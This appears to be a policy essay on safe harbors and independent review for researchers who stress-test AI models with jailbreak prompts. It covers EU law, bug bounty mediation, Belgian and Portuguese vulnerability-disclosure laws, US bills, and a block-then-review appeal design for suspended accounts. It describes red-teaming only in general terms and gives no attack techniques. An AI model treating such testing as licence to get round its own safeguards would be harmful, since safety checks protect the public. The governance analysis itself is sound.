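On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (*Gesetz über digitale Dienste*, 2026). It has not designated Claude. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that OpenAI's new duties start in January 2027 and include giving data to vetted researchers. A university team could then ask for internal records on how ChatGPT chooses its news sources. It is less clear whether the team could ask about conversations that don't involve a web search, but Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for including them because the law also covers systems related to the designated service.

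Even for ChatGPT, article 40 provides access to data but doesn't permit attacks on the model, waive the usage policy or stop the company from closing an account. It therefore offers very little to someone who wants to send 5,000 hostile prompts.

Article 21 probably doesn't help a suspended ChatGPT user. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* describes it as a remedy for disputes with "online platforms", and the Commission put ChatGPT in a separate category, search engines. A private conversation full of jailbreak attempts almost certainly wouldn't count as a platform, though a chatbot feature that lets users publish material to everyone might.

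### Mediation by bug bounty platforms

Security researchers already have a modest form of outside review. HackerOne, which hosts Anthropic's bounty, and Bugcrowd, which has hosted OpenAI's, both offer to mediate when a researcher and a company disagree about a report or the company stops answering. A mediator reads the report, hears from both sides and tries to get them to agree.

Mediation is cheap, and the mediators know the subject. They also have the report and the correspondence, so they avoid the evidence problem that the EU's dispute bodies face. Mediation might have helped the student whose June report Anthropic ignored, because a mediator could have found out whether anybody had opened it.

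But only the company is the platform's customer, and a mediator can't order it to reopen a Claude account or drop a lawsuit. Most disputes are about how serious a flaw is and how much it is worth, not whether someone acted in good faith. Neither platform seems to publish regular figures on how often mediation changes the result. A researcher whose work falls outside the bounty's scope, as most research on model behaviour does, may have no report to mediate.

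### Laws that take the decision from the company

Belgium has gone further by writing the conditions into law. Since February 2023 it has protected people who look for security vulnerabilities without the owner's permission, and it kept this protection in its 2024 cybersecurity act. Researchers must:

- act without fraudulent intent or intent to harm
- send a first report to the owner and the national authority, the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium, within 24 hours of finding the flaw, and a full report within 72 hours
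- do no more than is necessary and proportionate to verify the flaw
- publish nothing about it without the Centre's consent.

Some sensitive public bodies, such as the intelligence services, must agree in advance. The Centre receives the reports and decides on publication, while prosecutors and judges decide whether someone met the conditions. The company can give evidence but does not take part in the decision.

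Portugal added a similar exemption to its cybercrime law in December 2025. Researchers must aim only to find flaws that they didn't create and to improve security by reporting them. They must immediately tell the owner and the national cybersecurity centre, and delete any data within ten days after the owner fixes the flaw. The law rules out phishing, malware and attacks that overload a system, and forbids seeking financial benefit beyond normal professional pay. It is uncertain how a court would treat a freelancer who lives on bounties, since bounties are that person's normal pay.

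Both countries have shown that a legislature can define good-faith research mainly by conduct and let neutral officials apply the definition. But these laws would do little for most AI researchers. They exempt security work from criminal charges, but not research on model behaviour, and an AI company could still close a researcher's account or sue for breach of contract. A Belgian student who tests servers in the United States may also need protection under American law. Belgium has only moved the veto over publication from the company to a state agency, which has no product to protect but may still prefer that findings stay unpublished.

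The UK is further behind, as its Computer Misuse Act of 1990 contained no specific defence for good-faith research. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said that the government was looking at a statutory defence for people who find and report vulnerabilities and meet certain safeguards. He didn't settle what the safeguards would be, and the defence would protect researchers only if Parliament enacted it. Even then, the protection would come fairly late, because a defendant typically raises a defence after prosecutors have brought charges.

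### State and federal bills in the United States

American legislators have so far left the decision with the companies. In August 2026, disclose.io found no safe harbor in ten AI bills from seven states. Four of the bills are already law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* also suggests that such laws could make things slightly worse, because they require large developers to plan for catastrophic cyberattacks, which gives them another reason to refuse requests that look like hacking. Disclose.io calls this an inference, and the companies were refusing such requests long before the bills existed.

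Connecticut's act has the most helpful wording. It defines a cyberattack as access "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization" that damages data or a system. A test that the owner has authorized is therefore not a cyberattack, and the developer doesn't have to plan for it as one. But as disclose.io points out, the definition is not a safe harbor. A developer can still treat an authorized test as misuse and close the account. The definition also depends on clear permission, and a promise not to sue may not count as permission on its own.

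In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) asked Congress to extend a proposed safe harbor for social media research to generative AI. They reported that several companies had said they would not change their policies until the government compelled them to. If that is still true, voluntary schemes for independent review will have difficulty attracting the companies that need them most.

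It is unclear whether any of the frontier AI bills that members of Congress put forward in late 2026 would protect outside researchers. Their main provisions would let a federal regulator evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones. Government testing could find some of the flaws that outside researchers find, but it would not stop a company from suing a student or suspending the student's account.

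### How the designs compare

| Design | Speed | Who pays | Expertise | Who sees confidential data | Can it bind the company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-review by universities | Depends on the university | Universities, perhaps with company credits | Strong in research, uneven in security | The university sees research plans | Only as far as the company agrees |
| Independent appeal, as Longpre and colleagues propose | About 30 days | Not settled | Depends on the reviewer | The reviewer would need the company's logs | Only if the company agrees |
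| EU vetting of researchers | Months | Public funds; universities bear the cost of applying | Regulators, still learning | The regulator sees plans; approved researchers see data | Yes |
| EU dispute bodies | 65 days on average at Appeals Centre Europe | Platforms | Strong on content rules | The body, if the platform cooperates | No |
| Bounty platform mediation | Potentially days or weeks | The company, as a customer | Strong in security | The platform already has the report | No |
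| Belgian and Portuguese law | Reports within hours or days; a court case can take years | Public funds, plus the researcher's own lawyer | Prosecutors and judges, with advice from the cybersecurity agency | Authorities and courts | Yes, on criminal charges |

None of these systems would work well for AI research if a developer copied it unchanged, because the binding ones are slow or cover the wrong subject, and the quick ones depend on the company's goodwill. But a developer can make a reviewer's decision binding without a new law by promising in its disclosure policy to accept the decision, much as companies already accept arbitration.

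The cost of independent review looks manageable if the reviewer hears only disputes about research. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals against account bans in the first half of 2026. At a hypothetical $500 per outside review, reviewing all of them would cost $199 million. If one appeal in a thousand came from a researcher, reviewing only those would cost about $199,000. This would require a way to identify the researchers, which is the best argument for some form of registration. Without it, fraudsters with banned accounts would also claim to be researchers.

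Funding arrangements can bias reviewers toward either side of a dispute. A reviewer whom Anthropic hires and can replace has a reason to please Anthropic. In the EU, platforms pay the dispute bodies but users choose which one to approach, so a body that often sides with users may attract more cases. Eder and colleagues report that User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of its concluded proceedings. That may reflect bad moderation and missing evidence more than bias, but letting one side choose the judge invites suspicion. Several AI developers could instead pay into a common fund, with a neutral administrator assigning reviewers at random. In September 2026 the Federation of American Scientists proposed a similar system for AI audits, in which a clearinghouse would accredit auditors and assign them to companies.

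Finding qualified reviewers may be harder than paying them. Few people can read the logs of a jailbreak study and tell careful work from an attack, and many of them have worked for an AI company or hope to. Others are friends or rivals of the researcher. A panel made up of a security expert, a research ethics expert and a lawyer would reduce the problem but cost more. Reviewers would also have to disclose their connections and agree in writing to keep customers' data and unfixed flaws secret.

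### Blocking first and reviewing afterwards

A slow outside review doesn't give a dangerous user extra time if the company can block the account at once and keep it blocked until the reviewer decides. Companies can object that any outside review is too slow when a user may be building a weapon, and the 65-day average at Appeals Centre Europe may seem to support them, but an immediate block addresses that danger. The delay instead harms honest researchers, who stay blocked while they wait.

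In Longpre and colleagues' procedure, the appeal already comes after the suspension. The company might have three days to send its reasons to the researcher and its logs to the reviewer, who could make a provisional decision by day 10 and a final one by day 30. These deadlines are only suggestions, but a doctoral student can cope with a month's delay much more easily than a year's.

The provisional decision can restore partial access. Claude Code already moves some flagged requests to an older model while the user keeps working. A reviewer could similarly restore a virologist's account for writing and data analysis but keep biological design blocked until the final decision. The researcher would also need a way to export transcripts during the suspension.

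The main danger is that a reviewer restores access to someone who then does serious harm. So for a short published list of subjects, such as enhancing viruses, the company should be able to refuse access even if the reviewer finds that the researcher acted in good faith. Anthropic banned the scientists in its biology cases without asserting that they intended harm, so it evidently doesn't need a finding of bad faith to protect the public. The reviewer would still decide whether the researcher keeps the legal safe harbor, and a researcher who lost access could at least show an employer or a journal that nobody had found misconduct.

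Secret evidence, such as a warning from an intelligence agency, is harder to review. A reviewer with a security clearance could read the warning and give the researcher a summary, as some courts do in national security cases. The researcher would then have to answer an accusation without knowing its details, which is unfair, though less unfair than having no independent person read the evidence.

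Temporary suspensions can also become permanent in practice. A company that loses a review on day 30 could flag the same account again on day 31, and an automated classifier might do so without anyone intending it. The policy would have to forbid a second suspension based on the same facts, and the company would have to adjust its filters for that project. If the company sends no evidence by the deadline, the block should end. For the listed dangerous subjects, the reviewer could instead extend the block for a short fixed period and disclose publicly that the company had not replied.
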